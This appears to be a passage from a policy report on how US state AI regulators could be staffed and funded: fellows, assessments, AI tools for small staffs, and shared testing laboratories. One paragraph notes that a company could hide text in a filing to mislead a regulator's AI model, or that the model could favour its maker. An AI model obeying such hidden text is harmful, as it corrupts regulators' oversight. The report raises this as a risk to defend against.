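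**Fellows and contractors.** *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, a draft by the technology policy group SCSP, compares four ways to staff a federal AI regulator. Permanent employees build knowledge and have fewer conflicts of interest, but they cost the most. A small permanent core with visiting fellows from industry and universities costs less and keeps skills current, but companies may hesitate to show their secrets to a fellow who will soon work for a competitor. Part-time contractors cost even less but raise the same conflicts, and there may be too few of them. A government-funded research center lasts longer and is more independent, but it may not save money.

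Fellows from universities seem safer for a state than people on loan from developers. An engineer who expects to return to a developer has the same reason to be lenient as an insurance commissioner who hopes to join an insurer, and the engineer's return date is already set. Industry experts could still help the state design tests, as long as they don't judge the results.

New York's research center at Binghamton is closest to SCSP's last option. It could do much of the testing office's work, so the state would need fewer than 49 employees of its own. Some of them would still have to be able to tell the center what to test and understand the results. Pollitt and Stern note that African regulators outsourced less than those in richer countries, partly because of cost and partly because they worried about managing consultants.

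### Assessments or a state budget

Colorado funds its utility commission through a fee on utilities, and the fee has to rise when the commission's costs do. The bill to add two commissioners would therefore have cost the state's general fund nothing, although the legislature still had to approve the spending.

Regulators that drew funding from assessments also had larger professional staffs in the electricity survey, but only in developed countries. In developing countries, regulators that drew funding from license fees had fewer professionals. Neither result shows that the funding source caused the difference.

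Offices without their own income can shrink before they open. Poland planned a new AI regulator whose board would include the competition, financial, broadcasting and telecommunications authorities. Poland wanted to put its few specialists in one place because it could not match private pay. After budget pressure, a February 2026 draft moved the unit that would do the daily work into a government ministry, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*. In the United States, Govern For America found that leading states had only just requested money for larger AI teams, and many officials expected to wait several budget cycles.

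An assessment is riskier with eight companies than with New York's 1,757 insurers. Suppose the state divides the cost among developers in proportion to their revenue, and one developer owes 40 percent. If that developer stopped operating in the state, the testing office would lose about $9 million until the others paid more. The developer might therefore have influence over the office without ever threatening to leave. The office could protect itself with a reserve fund worth a year of its budget, or with a cap on any one company's share.

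### AI tools for small staffs

Regulators have started using AI themselves. At the end of 2025, New York's Department of Financial Services adopted its first policy on staff use of AI, covering supervision, research and investigations. Asrow told legislators that using AI also helps staff understand its risks and limits. Colorado's technology office is considering automated screening for routine reviews, with a person still involved.

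The best available figure on time saved comes from Pennsylvania, where 175 state employees tried ChatGPT. Govern For America reports that it saved them more than 90 minutes a day. That figure may be too high if it comes from the employees' own estimates. But AI models have improved greatly since the trial, so a repeat would probably find larger savings.

Ninety minutes is about 19 percent of an eight-hour day. If every task took that much less time, the testing office would need 41 posts instead of 49, and the examination office 20 instead of 23. The desk review office would still need 12 to have two people in every field. AI tools could change that only if they let one person cover two fields reliably. They might, since a cybersecurity expert with a good model can now understand much more of a report on biological risk, but someone still has to notice when the model is wrong.

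AI will probably save more staff time where a computer can check the result. An AI system can compare 40 model reports overnight and list every test that appeared last year but is missing now, and an analyst can confirm each item in minutes. It is harder to confirm a system's opinion that a company's safety argument is sound.

An AI office also has a problem that Pennsylvania's employees did not, because most of the best models belong to the companies it regulates. If analysts use one developer's model to read a rival's confidential report, the report may pass through the first developer's servers. The model could also be biased toward its maker, and a company could hide text in a filing to mislead the model. Running a freely downloadable model on the state's own computers would solve the confidentiality problem, though the results would be somewhat worse.

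Developers can use the same tools to write longer reports. If an office reads twice as fast but the filings double in length, review takes as long as before, so a page limit may save more time than better software.

### The case for a small office

Twelve people can read everything that eight companies have to file and still have time for difficult questions. They don't all have to be new hires, because an office inside a large department can borrow lawyers and investigators, as well as computer systems. New York's Department of Financial Services can evidently hire quickly too, since it increased the staff of its insurance fraud bureau by 28 percent in six months.

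Outsiders would also do some of the work for free. Researchers and journalists read the published frameworks, and governments with larger teams test the models.

State-licensed auditors, which the proposed second RAISE Act would require, could also take over much of the examining. If each audit took 2,500 hours and the state repeated a fifth of the work, as the colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat, checking eight audits a year would take 4,000 hours. The state would need fewer than three people for this, plus whoever licenses the auditors.

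But a small office still has to employ people who understand the subject. In 2023, California's legislature ordered an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies used. The state's technology department sent agencies two emails and reported that there were none. Siegel Singh disputes this, citing several public examples, including a system that scores unemployment claims for possible fraud. Some of the other examples, such as a chatbot for students, may not be high-risk, but the fraud score could affect whether someone receives benefits. A specialist would probably have known to ask about it.

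### The case for sharing the work

If New York, California and Illinois each built the testing office, they would need 96 technical staff between them, slightly more than the UK institute had in 2025. The three states would compete for the same few people to test the same models.

Sharing a laboratory would be much cheaper for each state than running its own. Testing adds about $14.3 million a year to the cost of the examination office, so three states splitting that equally would each pay about $4.8 million. Smaller states could join for less. Even the desk review office could be hard for them to sustain, since it would be nearly half the size of Wyoming's whole insurance department.

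Besides the financial benefits, cooperation could help states get access to unreleased models. A developer might refuse to give one state access, especially if it could delay the model's release there. Refusing several large states would be harder, and refusing the federal government harder still. Christoph points out that other governments could also build on what the EU learns from its access to models and their source code, if they can use the resulting information.

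Sharing a laboratory has drawbacks too. It would need a steady budget from several legislatures, and each state would have to trust the others with trade secrets. A federal laboratory could avoid most of these problems, but a new administration could close it or change its priorities. States that had relied on it entirely would then have no experts of their own, and developers could release several new models before the states hired some.
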